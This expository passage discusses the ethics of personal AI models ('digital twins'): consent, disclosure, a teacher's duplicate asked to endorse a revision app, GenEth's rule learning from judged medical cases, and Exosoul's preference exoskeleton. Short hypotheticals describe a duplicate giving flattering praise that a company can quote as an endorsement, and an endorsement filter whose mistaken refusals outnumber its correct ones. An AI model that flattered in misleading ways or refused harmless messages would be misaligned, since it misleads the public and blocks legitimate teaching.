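A model cannot verify that its makers obtained consent. If someone trains a twin on Maya's stolen e-mails and adds a false record of her permission, the twin will follow that record. No rule inside the model can make a "shadow twin" legitimate, which is Bonagiri and colleagues' term for a model built without the person's knowledge or meaningful consent.

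The rule against commitments shows why it matters how a rule is encoded. A written instruction not to commit Maya to anything works only if the language model follows it. It is safer for the programmer to give the twin no access to her signature or bank account. But a twin that can send e-mail can still make a promise, such as "see you Friday with the drawings", so the programmer also has to check the text or let the twin write only drafts.

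Disclosure has a similar weakness. It requires less than the honesty principle in the digital-me list, since the twin only has to be truthful about what it is, but a notice at the top of a chat is lost when a client copies one sentence into another document. Bonagiri and colleagues also distinguish between a message that Maya signs, one that carries her twin's label, and one that the twin drafts and she approves. The twin can label the draft, but it cannot check whether Maya read it before clicking "approve".

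These rules threaten fidelity less than a rule such as "be polite" does. A twin that must be polite misreports Maya's mood, but one that must identify itself as a twin can still give her blunt opinion of a design. Disclosure can conflict with fidelity if Maya wants the twin to pass as her. The disclosure rule should then take priority, because it protects the people she would be deceiving.

### A teacher's duplicate and a revision app

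Fenwick and Jurcys describe LuFlot, a text-based agent built on the philosopher Luciano Floridi's work, which his students can use to discuss his ideas. Suppose Mr Hall, a chemistry teacher, consents to a similar duplicate that tutors his pupils at night. A company then asks the duplicate for two sentences recommending its revision app. Public Knowledge's *Digital Replicas, Part I* warns that unscrupulous companies could use replicas for endorsements and advertising without permission.

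A designer might write this rule: "Do not send a reply that expresses approval of a product in Hall's name unless his recorded consent covers that product. Instead, explain that you are a model with no authority to endorse products, and say how to contact Hall."

To apply the rule, the system has to detect that a product is involved, judge whether the reply would read as approval, and check the consent record. An ordinary program can do the last step if the record lists approved products. The first two steps require interpreting language, so in practice a language model has to do them.

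The duplicate would still need the rule if it predicted Hall's opinions better. Even if it correctly predicts that he would recommend the app, that doesn't give it permission to recommend the app for him. When it refuses, it must also avoid suggesting that he dislikes the app.

The company's direct request is easier to handle than a pupil's question about whether the app explains titration correctly. Answering the pupil is part of the duplicate's job, but the company could quote "yes, its explanation is excellent" as an endorsement. A strict rule would stop the duplicate from teaching. It might even prevent the duplicate from recommending the course textbook, which is also a product, unless Hall remembered to list it as an exception.

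Mistaken refusals could outnumber correct ones. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 messages are requests for an endorsement, and the system catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 2% of the other 990. It would then refuse 9 endorsement requests and about 20 harmless messages, so more than two-thirds of its refusals would be mistakes.

An agreeable duplicate could also break the rule while appearing to follow it. The philosopher Peter Singer has a chatbot that imitates him. According to a BMJ blog, he said "there is nothing it gets really wrong", but agreed that it was less confrontational than he is. If Hall's duplicate has the same tendency, it might write, "This looks like a wonderful resource, but I can't formally endorse it", and the company could quote only the first half.

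Other failures happen outside the conversation. The company could ask the duplicate whether quick feedback helps pupils revise, then print its honest "yes" beside a picture of the app. The duplicate could not detect this plan from the question. Someone with a copy of the duplicate could also delete the rule. Hall would then need a contract, a record of what his duplicate wrote, or a law against false endorsements.

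### Whether the word "twin" misleads

A duplicate's endorsement is valuable to the company only because people mistakenly attach Hall's authority to it. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) argue in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* that the term "digital twin" encourages this mistake. In engineering, where the term comes from, a digital twin is a model of a physical system, such as a turbine, that is kept up to date with sensor data. Engineers don't confuse the model with the turbine, but a grieving relative may feel that a "twin" preserves the person, and a family deciding for a patient may defer to a "psychological twin" even when they have information that it lacks.

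Annoni and colleagues consider three things the twin metaphor could mean, and conclude that current systems fail on all three. A twin might produce output recognisably similar to the person's. It might also draw on the full range of information that shaped the person and act consistently across every part of life. On the most demanding reading, a twin must have conscious experience like the person's.

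Their weakest argument is about output. It relies on an experiment in which researchers put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and collected four answers to each from his duplicate. Annoni and colleagues report that experts on his work and readers of a philosophy blog could reliably tell his answers from the duplicate's, while Danaher and Nyholm describe the duplicate's writing as potentially hard to distinguish from his. Both descriptions can be accurate if readers did better than chance but still made many mistakes. The study dates from 2024 at the latest, so it is little evidence about current models.

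The second reading may also set the standard too high. A turbine's digital twin tracks quantities such as temperature and pressure and leaves out much else, so a partial model can still be a twin in the original sense. But engineers do measure how well the model matches the turbine. A company that sells Maya a "twin" without measuring its fidelity to a named target is claiming credibility it has not earned.

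Whether the word itself changes how people behave is an open question. Annoni and colleagues cite an experiment in which people favoured social reform when a text described crime as a "virus" and tougher enforcement when it described crime as a "predator". They call for studies of how users respond to different labels for personal models. Voinea and colleagues, whose proposal they discuss, criticise the term for the opposite reason, because a twin is a separate person and these models are supposed to simulate the person themselves. They prefer "AI SIM", short for "AI Simulated Mind".

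The best reply to Annoni and colleagues draws on Bonagiri and colleagues' position that regulation should depend on what a system does, not on its name. Clients who receive e-mails in Maya's style, signed with her name, will treat them as hers even if the vendor calls the product a "linguistic pattern engine", one of the alternative names that Annoni and colleagues discuss.

The name still matters for disclosure. Telling a client "I am Maya's digital twin" satisfies the transparency condition but may encourage the client to rely on the reply. The client can better judge how far to trust it if the disclosure is "This is an automated reply that Maya has not read."

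### Permissions for a cognitive digital twin

Bonagiri and colleagues propose to govern these systems along five dimensions: the authority the twin has, how much it does without instruction, who can inspect and control it, who answers for harm, and who can obtain or refuse one. The first two need separate limits, because a twin that starts many tasks on its own but can only make suggestions is less dangerous than one that can also sign contracts.

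Their proposal for layered consent is the easiest to turn into rules. It replaces a single "I agree" with separate permissions for collecting data, modelling the person's thinking, running simulations, intervening, acting as a proxy, sharing with third parties and using the model for something new. Maya could let her twin draft messages but not send them, attend meetings but not agree to deadlines, and read work documents but not private messages. A program can store these choices as logical rules and check them before each action.

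Broad permissions leave what Bonagiri and colleagues call an "authorization gap". If Maya allows the twin to "handle scheduling", it could move a client's deadline, which she would never have approved. Narrower permissions reduce the gap but require her to answer more questions in advance or approve more actions one by one. If they are too narrow, it would be quicker for her to write the e-mails herself.

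A model can pose other risks even when it never acts for anyone. In the paper's other example, a mental-health clinic uses a model of a patient, Diego, to predict how he would respond to having his family involved in his treatment. The model sends no messages and makes no promises, so rules about disclosure and commitments don't apply. But the clinic may trust the prediction over Diego's own statement that involving his family would harm him.

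Most of the protection therefore has to come from the clinic. Bonagiri and colleagues would require high-risk users to record when a model influenced a decision, submit simulations to independent review and test whether the model measures what it is meant to measure. They would also let people pause a model or retire one that is out of date. Diego could object that "this does not represent me" without proving a technical fault. Bonagiri and colleagues propose these measures for hypothetical systems and do not report a trial of them.

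Permissions also leave much of the twin's conduct undecided. Maya's settings might allow it to draft feedback for the junior designer, but they would not determine whether it should say so when the designer's work is weak.

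## GenEth: learning a principle from judged cases

Whether Maya's twin should tell the junior designer that his work is weak depends on how she weighs honesty against kindness. Many people find it easier to judge a case like this than to state the principle behind their judgment. GenEth is a program that infers a principle from judged cases. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built it to capture what ethicists agree on, not to model one person. But the method would work on anyone's judgments, so a designer could use it to give a personal model an explicit principle.

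### Ross's duties and the missing procedure

GenEth grew out of MedEthEx, a prototype adviser for health workers. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) say they first tried a utilitarian program called Jeremy, after Jeremy Bentham. For each person affected, the user rated how pleasant an action would be, from −2 to 2, and how likely that was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). The program multiplied the two numbers, added the results and recommended the action with the highest total. They gave up on this approach because maximizing total pleasure can justify violating someone's rights, for example by killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

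They turned instead to W. D. Ross, who listed seven prima facie duties: to keep promises (fidelity), make amends for wrongs (reparation), return favours (gratitude), treat people as they deserve (justice), do the most good (beneficence), do the least harm (nonmaleficence) and develop one's own abilities (self-improvement). *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) recounts Ross's example of someone who can prevent a serious accident only by breaking a promise. The duty to keep the promise is real, but the duty to prevent harm is stronger, so all things considered the person should break the promise.

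Anderson and colleagues object that Ross's reliance on intuition to weigh the duties lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing, because they can always say that the convenient duty matters more. They proposed learning a procedure for weighing the duties from cases on which ethicists already agree.

### Scoring a refusal

MedEthEx handles a single dilemma. A competent adult patient refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended, and the worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties apply: to prevent harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy. They come from a well-known list of four in medical ethics, and the fourth, justice, isn't relevant to this dilemma.

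An ethicist scores each action on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. On autonomy, trying again scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the patient's decision is fully autonomous and +1 if not. A decision is fully autonomous if the patient makes it with enough understanding, without outside pressure, and without the distorting effect of pain, medication or irrational fear.

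In the first training case, a patient has an infection that will probably kill him if untreated. Because of long-standing religious beliefs, he refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure it. Accepting the refusal scores −2 on harm, −2 on good and +2 on autonomy, and trying again to persuade him scores +2, +2 and −1. The ethicist judges that the worker should accept the refusal, so the program subtracts the scores for trying again from the scores for accepting, which gives (−4, −4, +3).

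The table shows all four training cases, with the scores in the order harm, good, autonomy. The last column gives the preferred action's scores minus the other action's.

| Case | Accept | Try again | Verdict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A religious patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic | (−2, −2, +2) | (+2, +2, −1) | Accept | (−4, −4, +3) |
| A patient believes a false rumour and refuses medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a virus | (0, −1, +1) | (0, +1, −1) | Accept | (0, −2, +2) |
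| A patient with incurable cancer, convinced he is free of it, refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months | (−1, −1, +1) | (+1, +1, −1) | Try again | (+2, +2, −2) |
| A depressed patient refuses simple surgery to remove a disfiguring growth | (0, −2, +1) | (0, +2, −1) | Try again | (0, +4, −2) |

The program also reverses the signs of each difference to make a negative example. For the antibiotic case, the negative example is (+4, +4, −3), which represents the wrong claim that trying again is better.

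### How the program finds a rule

Inductive logic programming is a kind of machine learning that searches for a logical rule that is true of every positive example and false of every negative one. In MedEthEx and GenEth, the rule has this form, where Δd₁ is the difference between two actions on the first duty and each v is a minimum that the program has to find:

Action 1 is preferable to action 2 if
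(Δd₁ ≥ v₁₁ and Δd₂ ≥ v₂₁ and …) or (Δd₁ ≥ v₁₂ and Δd₂ ≥ v₂₂ and …) or …

Each bracket is a clause, and a case satisfies the principle if it satisfies any one clause. The search starts with one clause whose minimums are as low as possible, here (−4, −4, −4). Every case satisfies that clause, including the four negative examples, so the program raises the minimums until no negative example passes. If this also excludes a positive example, the program starts another clause to cover it.

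The autonomy differences of the negative examples are −3, −2, +2 and +2, so an autonomy minimum of 3 excludes them all. But only the antibiotic case still passes. The program therefore adds a clause for the virus case. An autonomy minimum of −1 excludes two of the negative examples, a harm minimum of −1 excludes the third, and a minimum of −3 on good excludes the last. Two further clauses cover the cancer and growth cases. With H, G and A for the differences on harm, good and autonomy, the finished rule is:

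- A ≥ 3, or
- H ≥ −1 and G ≥ −3 and A ≥ −1, or
- H ≥ 1 and A ≥ −2, or
- G ≥ 3 and A ≥ −2.

Under this rule, the health worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Otherwise the worker should accept the refusal. Training used four of the dilemma's 18 possible cases (three levels of harm, three of lost benefit and two of autonomy), and the resulting rule gives a verdict on all 18.

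The other 14 verdicts are partly guesswork. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that other rules would also fit the training cases and that their program favours rules that constrain as few duties as possible. They treat the guesses as provisional. If an ethicist rejects one, it becomes a new training case and the program revises the rule.

GenEth extends the method to other dilemmas and does not need a list of duties in advance. The main example in *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) is whether a car should take control from its driver. The first case, in which the driver steers round an object into a clear lane, involves preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. In the third, the driver is speeding to a hospital, so the ethicist adds keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm to people. The program infers each duty from the verdict on which action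 is better. It infers a duty to maximise a feature present in the better action and a duty to minimise one present in the worse action.

GenEth learned a rule with five clauses from six driving cases. One clause makes an action preferable whenever it does better at staying in lane, and another whenever it does better at preventing harm. Suppose a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a child, and the automatic control would keep the car in its lane. The lane clause favours taking control and the harm clause favours leaving her alone, so the rule treats the two actions as equally good. Anderson and Anderson say that six cases cannot cover everything an assisted-driving system might face, and that more cases would refine the rule.

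### Two people, two rules

To illustrate how the method could serve a personal model, suppose Maya and her brother Leo each judge the four medical cases. Maya agrees with the ethicist on all four, so her rule is the one above. Leo agrees about the virus and the cancer but reverses the other two verdicts. He thinks the health worker should try again with the religious patient, because a life is at stake, and should leave the man with the growth alone, because nothing bad will happen to him.

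Leo's positive examples are (+4, +4, −3), (0, −2, +2), (+2, +2, −2) and (0, −4, +2). Two clauses are enough to cover them and exclude their opposites:

- H ≥ 1, or
- H ≥ −1 and A ≥ −1.

Leo's rule puts preventing harm first, followed by the patient's wishes if harm does not decide between the options. The treatment's benefit plays no part. His rule and Maya's give different verdicts in 7 of the 18 possible cases. In one of them, a woman understands the risks of refusing a blood-pressure tablet but refuses it because it makes her dizzy. Accepting her decision scores (−1, −1, +2) and trying again scores (+1, +1, −1). Maya's rule favours accepting because the autonomy difference is 3, while Leo's favours trying again because the harm difference is 2.

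A personal model with either rule could show the clause behind each recommendation and the case that produced that clause. Leo could also read his rule and object to it. He may not have meant that a doctor should never press a patient to accept a large benefit. If he changes his verdict on the growth to "try again", the program adds a clause, G ≥ 3, and narrows the one about autonomy.

Anderson and colleagues describe this movement between cases and principles as a version of the philosopher John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium". Builders of a personal model can use it to move from a person's choices towards the values that person endorses, provided that the person takes part. If a company derived Leo's rule from his old e-mails and never showed it to him, the rule would still be explicit, but he would have had no chance to correct it.

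The purpose would differ from GenEth's in one important way. Anderson and Anderson argue that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. A personal model, however, is useful largely because people disagree, since Maya and Leo could share one model if everyone gave the ethicist's verdicts.

### The test against ethicists

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's rules with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about four kinds of dilemma: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (about 88%) matched the system's. On each question, most of the ethicists agreed with the system. Disagreement was most common over whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx was built for.

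This evidence is weaker than it seems, because about 60% of the questions came from the training cases, and a GenEth rule reproduces its training verdicts by design. On those questions, the test could only measure whether other ethicists shared the judgments used in training. One of the five ethicists was the project's own, who agreed with the system every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112, or about 85%.

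For a personal model, the individual results matter more than the total. The four outside ethicists disagreed with the system on 3, 3, 4 and 7 questions. A rule built on consensus disagreed with one ethicist on a quarter of the questions, even though most of them came from cases chosen because ethicists were expected to agree. Nobody has tested a rule trained on some of one person's verdicts against the rest of that person's verdicts.

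### Who chooses the duties and the scale

A rule can only refer to duties that someone has entered. If Maya would accept a refusal partly because treatment would exhaust the patient's family, neither her rule nor Leo's could include that reason. GenEth lets its user add duties, but the user has to notice that one is missing.

Philosophers also disagree about what belongs on the list. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that a properly programmed machine may have only one duty, to bring about enough expected welfare. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) tests language models with six of Ross's seven duties and leaves out gratitude. Someone who often thinks about what she owes her old teachers would consider that a serious omission.

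The scale matters as much as the list, though less obviously. Anderson and colleagues chose logical rules over numerical weights because they found that weights could not express how the duties interact. Their own cases show this. Let h, g and a be the weights on harm, good and autonomy. The antibiotic verdict requires 3a > 4(h + g), and the cancer verdict requires h + g > a. Together they imply 3a > 4a, which is impossible if respecting autonomy counts in an action's favour.

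But the conflict comes from the scores. If the ethicist had given +6 instead of +2 for accepting a fully autonomous refusal, weights of 1.1 for harm, 0.6 for good and 1 for autonomy would reproduce the learned rule's verdict in all 18 cases. Whoever sets the top of the autonomy scale therefore helps decide how much suffering a patient's free choice can outweigh, and may see this as a technical matter. In a personal model, the represented person should make that decision.

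### When a person's judgments conflict

Suppose Maya judges two cases with identical scores and says "accept" in one and "try again" in the other. No rule can fit both verdicts, because each case is a negative example for the other. GenEth detects this contradiction. Anderson and Anderson reason that if both verdicts are correct, the cases must differ in some way the scores do not show. The ethicist then has to add a feature that only one case has, or use a finer scale that separates them.

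That assumption is sensible for ethicists who have discussed a case and reached agreement. It is less safe for one person, who may have been tired the first time or have changed her mind since. The program can also remove any contradiction if it has enough features. For example, if Maya judged one of the cases on a Friday, it could learn a rule in which Fridays matter. A careful designer would ask her why the cases differ before adding a feature, and would accept "I don't know" as an answer.

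Newer versions of inductive logic programming can tolerate some contradictions. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses a system called ILASP to learn the structure of tasks from unreliable observations. Each example has a penalty, which the system incurs if it leaves that example unexplained. With Maya's verdicts, the program could treat one odd verdict as an exception and keep the rule simple. Someone would still have to set the penalties, and if they are too low, the program will discard a considered judgment because it was unusual.

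Another option is to leave the conflict unresolved. In *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025) treat ethical principles as assumptions that other arguments can defeat. They put weights on the facts of a situation but not on the principles. The system works out the possible resolutions and gives each one a number so the user can judge how serious a violation she is willing to accept. This suits a model that advises Maya but is no use to one that has to speak for her while she is unconscious.

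### From a description to a score

Someone must turn a patient's story into numbers before either rule can be applied. In MedEthEx, the user's answers to a set of questions led to a score for each duty. The questions can guide the user's judgment but cannot replace it. Suppose a doctor suspects that the religious patient is refusing the antibiotic because of pressure from his family. The decision is then not fully autonomous, so accepting it scores +1 on autonomy instead of +2. This one-point change makes the difference in favour of trying again (+4, +4, −2), which satisfies the third clause of Maya's rule and reverses the verdict in a matter of life and death.

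Later projects also had difficulty turning duties into measurable quantities. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (2022) reports this problem for an advisory system based on the same three duties.

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, give the best measure of the size of the problem. They wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two reasonable options, and marked each option as promoting, violating or not affecting four values: autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. Like GenEth, their method subtracts one option's scores from the other's, but it then fits a numerical weight to each value. When eight physicians marked the cases again without seeing the original marks, any two of them agreed 59% of the time on average. They rarely took opposite sides, since in 83% of the disagreements one physician thought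 a value was at stake and the other did not.

When the physicians' marks replaced the originals, the top-ranked value stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 language models in the study, and the full ranking stayed the same for only 2, even though the models' choices had not changed. A ranking of Maya's values could shift in the same way if a different person scored her cases.

Chandak and colleagues also asked 25 physicians to choose an option in all 50 dilemmas. In 24 of the cases, neither option won more than 70% of the votes, so the physicians' choices varied considerably. Yet for 14 of the 25, the choices were not enough to rule out equal weights on all four values. Answering 50 difficult questions takes about an hour, longer than most people will tolerate, and for many of them it still would not establish a distinctive profile.

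### Adding a language model

Language models can now do much of the work that GenEth left to people. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) proposed using inductive logic programming to learn detailed ethical rules for chatbots. More recent projects use language models to read the situation, write the rules or search for them.

The most obvious use for a language model is reading the situation. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) uses one to find features that distinguish groups of moral scenarios, such as whether the victim consented, and to mark which scenarios have each feature. A simpler program then learns from people's judgments how much weight to give each feature, and anyone can read those weights. The same method would let Maya's twin score an incoming message without asking her. But physicians revised the value marks in 36% of Chandak and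 colleagues' final cases after language models had helped to prepare them, which suggests that someone should check the twin's scores.

A logical check can catch some errors. In the system described in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a language model extracts dilemmas from text and writes the competing duties as logical constraints, and a program called a solver checks whether those constraints contradict each other. The solver cannot check whether they describe the situation correctly. If the language model records a patient's frightened refusal as fully autonomous, the solver may detect no contradiction, and the patient may die.

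Language models can also write rules from general principles, which reverses GenEth's direction. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) presents a prototype in which a user enters a planning problem and a principle such as beneficence. That principle might justify a self-driving car taking an unauthorised shortcut if the passenger needs urgent medical care, but not if she is on a leisure trip. The language model proposes rules for the situation, and the user edits them and rates the importance of each ethical feature from 1 to 5. After the user reviews the resulting code, an ordinary planning program produces one plan with the rules and one without.

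Maya could learn a lot from comparing the two plans side by side, because she would see what her principle changes. But she probably couldn't use the current prototype, because users have to check code in a specialised planning language. In an earlier evaluation, with a language model that is now old, the method generated usable code 82.2% of the time.

Finding a rule is harder. *Legal Rule Induction* (2025) found that the language models of the time struggled to work out the rule shared by a set of similar court cases, although training on such cases helped considerably. *ADVENT* (2026) uses a language model to invent the concepts that a rule needs, which in GenEth was the ethicist's task. A logic program then tests each concept on examples. In preliminary experiments, the language model sometimes proposed concepts that were too specific to generalise, which is the Friday problem again.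 The tests can partly remedy this, but only with enough examples, and a person who has judged four cases has supplied few.

*ALBI* (2026) goes further and has the language model propose the rules themselves. Its designers were concerned that the model might rely on the names in the data rather than the examples, so they built a test that replaces the names with meaningless ones.

That test would be especially valuable for a personal model. A language model's training data includes much writing about harm and autonomy, including the standard view that doctors should respect a competent patient's refusal. If asked to explain Leo's verdicts, the model could produce the ethicists' rule and treat his answer about the antibiotic as a mistake. If the designer relabels the duties as d₁, d₂ and d₃ and the model then finds a different rule, other people's ethics probably influenced the first one. With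 only four cases, the designer can also check by hand whether a rule fits all of Leo's verdicts.

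## Exosoul: personal preferences inside legal limits

GenEth learns rules that fit whatever verdicts a person gives, so those rules could recommend something illegal. Exosoul, a research project at the University of L'Aquila and the Gran Sasso Science Institute in Italy, confines a person's preferences to the choices the law leaves open. Its researchers want to build a "software exoskeleton" that stands between a person and the websites, apps and machines she deals with. The project's site, EXOSOUL, describes it as a shield that blocks or changes any interaction that conflicts with her ethical and privacy preferences. It might be a software library on her devices or, eventually, a chip in her body.

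An exoskeleton is a narrower kind of personal model than Maya's twin because it only has to choose as she would, without imitating her writing or posing as her. *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (Autili, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Exosoul project began over ten years earlier and that philosophers, psychologists, sociologists and lawyers work on it alongside computer scientists.

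Someone might want an exoskeleton because autonomous systems can block choices that the law allows. *The Challenge of Human Dignity in the Era of Autonomous Systems* describes a system that serves people strictly in order of arrival, which prevents a user from giving up her place to an older woman. The swap is legal, but the programmers didn't provide for it. The essay warns that autonomous systems will take over many such choices.

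### Hard ethics and soft ethics

Exosoul's central distinction, between hard and soft ethics, comes from a 2018 paper by Luciano Floridi. In Exosoul's version, hard ethics consists of laws and commonly accepted norms, which the maker of a system has to build in and a user may not switch off. Soft ethics consists of a person's own moral preferences within those limits. *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world* (Donati, Gozzano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a website that sells train tickets. Hard ethics requires the site to comply with European data-protection law. The choice to pay extra to offset carbon emissions falls under soft ethics, so Maya's exoskeleton could make it for her.

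One formula sums up the scheme. Let s be a situation, H(s) the set of actions that hard ethics permits in it, and U(a, s) a score for how highly the person's preferences rank action a. Then

choice(s) = argmax U(a, s), over all a in H(s),

which means that the exoskeleton picks the permitted action with the highest score. Preferences can reorder the permitted actions but can't add to them. An AI company's rules for its own model could shrink H(s) further, but Exosoul's limits come from law and shared norms.

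*The Challenge of Human Dignity* applies the idea to two rented self-driving cars, A and B, heading for the same parking space at a shopping centre. By default, the space goes to the nearer car, A. The passenger in B is in poor health and has let her car disclose this. The passenger in A is disposed to be generous to people in poor health, so A leaves the space to B.

Suppose A's passenger scores parking close by at 2 and helping someone in poor health at 3. Before B's message arrives, taking the space scores 2 and leaving it scores 0, so A would take it. After the message, leaving the space scores 3, so A drives on. Blocking the lane until B gives up is outside H(s), so A would not do it even if its passenger scored it at 10. If B's passenger keeps her health private, A has no reason to give way.

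### From questionnaires to dispositions

The project has changed how it identifies a person's preferences. Its first questionnaire measured general traits such as idealism, honesty, Machiavellianism and narcissism. In *Ethical Preferences in the Digital World*, Alfieri, Donati and colleagues (2023) say they changed their approach mainly because labels such as "idealistic" or "Machiavellian" did little to predict what people would do in particular circumstances.

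The new questionnaire has thirteen short scenarios. In one, the queue machine at a post office breaks down as you are about to leave, and a clerk starts writing numbered cards by hand. Do you stop and help? After answering yes or no, people rate from 1 to 5 how much four things influenced their choice: the consequences for others, the consequences for themselves, their personal experience and respect for the law. Unlike pairwise comparison, the questionnaire collects people's reasons directly.

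Of 122 participants, 88 completed the questionnaire, taking 26 minutes on average. Asked whether they would steal ripe fruit from a private park with an open gate, 86% said no, and they gave respect for the law an average rating of 4.04. But they gave personal experience 4.01, and it was rated highly in most scenarios whichever way people answered. Alfieri and colleagues concede that this makes the personal experience rating not very informative, and plan to replace it with two ratings, one for the satisfaction a choice brings and one for how it looks to others. They also compared people's answers only with one another, not with what those people later did.

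Donati and colleagues' 2026 model represents the preferences behind such answers as dispositions. A disposition is a tendency that shows only under the right conditions, as a glass is fragile even when nobody drops it. Each disposition takes a setting and a set of available actions and returns one of the actions. The setting is a list of true or false statements, which for the fruit scenario include "private property", "no one observing", "access control not activated" and "presence of desirable object". Each action has four numbers from 1 to 5, which describe its consequences for others, its consequences for oneself, its fit with social norms and its fit with personal experience. Leaving the fruit might be (5, 2, 5, 4) and taking it (1, 4, 1, 3). If the park is public, the social norms number for taking it rises from 1 to 3.

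The model is meant to cover situations that are not in the questionnaire. Suppose a newspaper's paywall fails one night while Maya's exoskeleton is collecting articles for her. All four statements about the fruit are true here too, so if she would leave the fruit, the exoskeleton should leave the articles. But Maya may see a difference that is not on the list, such as that the fruit, unlike the articles, will rot if it is left. Donati and colleagues suggest that some people would change their answer if fruit were already lying on the ground.

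They also assume that a person who helps in one situation will help in similar ones. When she doesn't, they presume that something, such as stress, interfered with her disposition to help. That may be true, but she may never have had a general disposition to help. The exoskeleton would then help on her behalf in situations where she would not have helped.

An earlier version of the model had a more serious problem. In *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions*, Donati, Assadi and colleagues (2024) wanted to check that a person's reasons fit her choice before inferring anything from it. They assumed that an "oracle" could do this and left building it to future work. The post-office scenario is supposed to test concern for others, so the oracle would reject the answer of anyone who helps the clerk but gives that concern a rating of 1. Maya might help because she once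 worked behind a counter. That is a good reason, but the oracle would discard her answer because the designers had a different reason in mind.

### Privacy profiles from fitness data

The project has also tried grouping people into shared profiles. *Leveraging Privacy Profiles to Empower Users in the Digital Society* (Di Ruscio, Inverardi and colleagues, 2022) used a dataset about privacy and fitness apps that other researchers had collected with a questionnaire and a simulator. The dataset has 444 questions and data fields: 202 about fitness, 113 about the app and 129 general ones.

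A program sorted people into three groups by how similar their answers and settings were. The researchers named the groups inattentive, attentive and solicitous, then trained a neural network to assign new people to them. A recommender system called PisaRec suggested privacy settings based on the choices of the most similar people in the same group.

The researchers first tested whether people's descriptions of themselves would work instead. Each participant had chosen one of four categories, such as "unconcerned" or "fence-sitter". The network could hardly predict these choices, with an AUC below 0.65 for every category (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). About 96% of participants closely matched someone who had chosen a different category. The network predicted the three computed groups better, with AUCs of 0.83, 0.85 and 0.76. Some improvement was to be expected, because the program had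 formed these groups from the same dataset used to train the network.

PisaRec's accuracy depended on how many of a person's settings it already had. In the table, precision is the share of its recommendations that were correct, and recall is the share of the person's remaining settings that it recommended.

| Settings already known | Best precision | Best recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.70 | below 0.40 |
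| 30% | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The two best figures in a table row may come from different tests, because recall rises as the list of recommendations gets longer. Even at its most precise, with half of the settings known, the system got one in seven recommendations wrong.

Di Ruscio and colleagues conclude that general questions, together with six of the app questions that would apply elsewhere, group people best. This matters because a profile based on general questions might also work for travel or smart-home devices. But their scores don't support the conclusion, because the full set of app questions produced tighter and better-separated groups than the general ones. The researchers had not yet tested the profiles outside fitness.

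### The controller, and what exists so far

An exoskeleton also needs a component that acts on the preferences. De Sanctis, Inverardi and Pelliccione (2024), in a shorter paper also called *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity*, propose a program that would generate it automatically. The program would take a description of a robot's mission and of people's ethical preferences, and produce a controller that mediates between the robot and the people. In a nursing home, the mission might be to bring residents their pills. The controller would also have to recognise when to hand over to a human, for example when a distressed resident needs compassion that a robot can't give.

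The closest thing to a working controller is RobEthiChor, which Memon, Filippone and colleagues (2026) tested on real robots. It uses people's ethical profiles to settle conflicts between robots, but someone has to supply the profiles.

| Part | Built or tested | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario questionnaire | 88 complete sets of answers | Predicting what a person does in new situations |
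| Privacy profiles | A recommender tested on fitness data | Use in other domains |
| Dispositions | A formal model with worked examples | Tests of the model on people |
| Controller | Negotiation software on real robots | Generating a controller from a person's preferences |
| "Active data" | None | Personal data that controls its own use and deletes itself |

None of these papers reports a system that takes someone all the way from the questionnaire to a working exoskeleton.

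### A profile shared with strangers

If PisaRec puts Maya in the "attentive" group, it will choose her settings based on the choices of up to fifteen people who resemble her. Those people may have had different reasons for their choices, so it is doubtful whether the settings reflect her own ethics.

Broad categories make this worse. *Systematic Review on Privacy Categorization* (Inverardi, Migliarini and Palmiero, 2023) traces such categories back to the American scholar Alan Westin, who classed about 55% of the US public as "pragmatists". Pragmatists weigh each request for their data on its merits, so an exoskeleton could predict little about Maya's decisions from the fact that she is one.

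Di Ruscio and colleagues conclude that self-descriptions do not reflect people's "real" privacy category and that administrators should do the profiling themselves. But the "real" category is only a summary of people's answers and settings. Inverardi and colleagues report that people's privacy attitudes often predict their behaviour poorly, and mention confusing settings, limited attention and all-or-nothing choices among the difficulties people face. Someone who calls herself protective but always clicks "accept all" may have been worn down. In that case, her self-description is closer to the values she endorses than her clicks are, and an exoskeleton that learned from her clicks would keep accepting everything on her behalf.

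The project's answer is that a profile is only a starting point, which Alfieri and colleagues want the exoskeleton to keep updating through interaction with the user. That is reasonable as long as Maya can see and correct her profile. However, EXOSOUL also hopes to relieve manufacturers of liability by shifting responsibility to users "according to their specified ethics". If Maya's exoskeleton reveals her location because fifteen strangers would have revealed theirs, she does not seem to have specified that choice herself.

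### Where the limit lies

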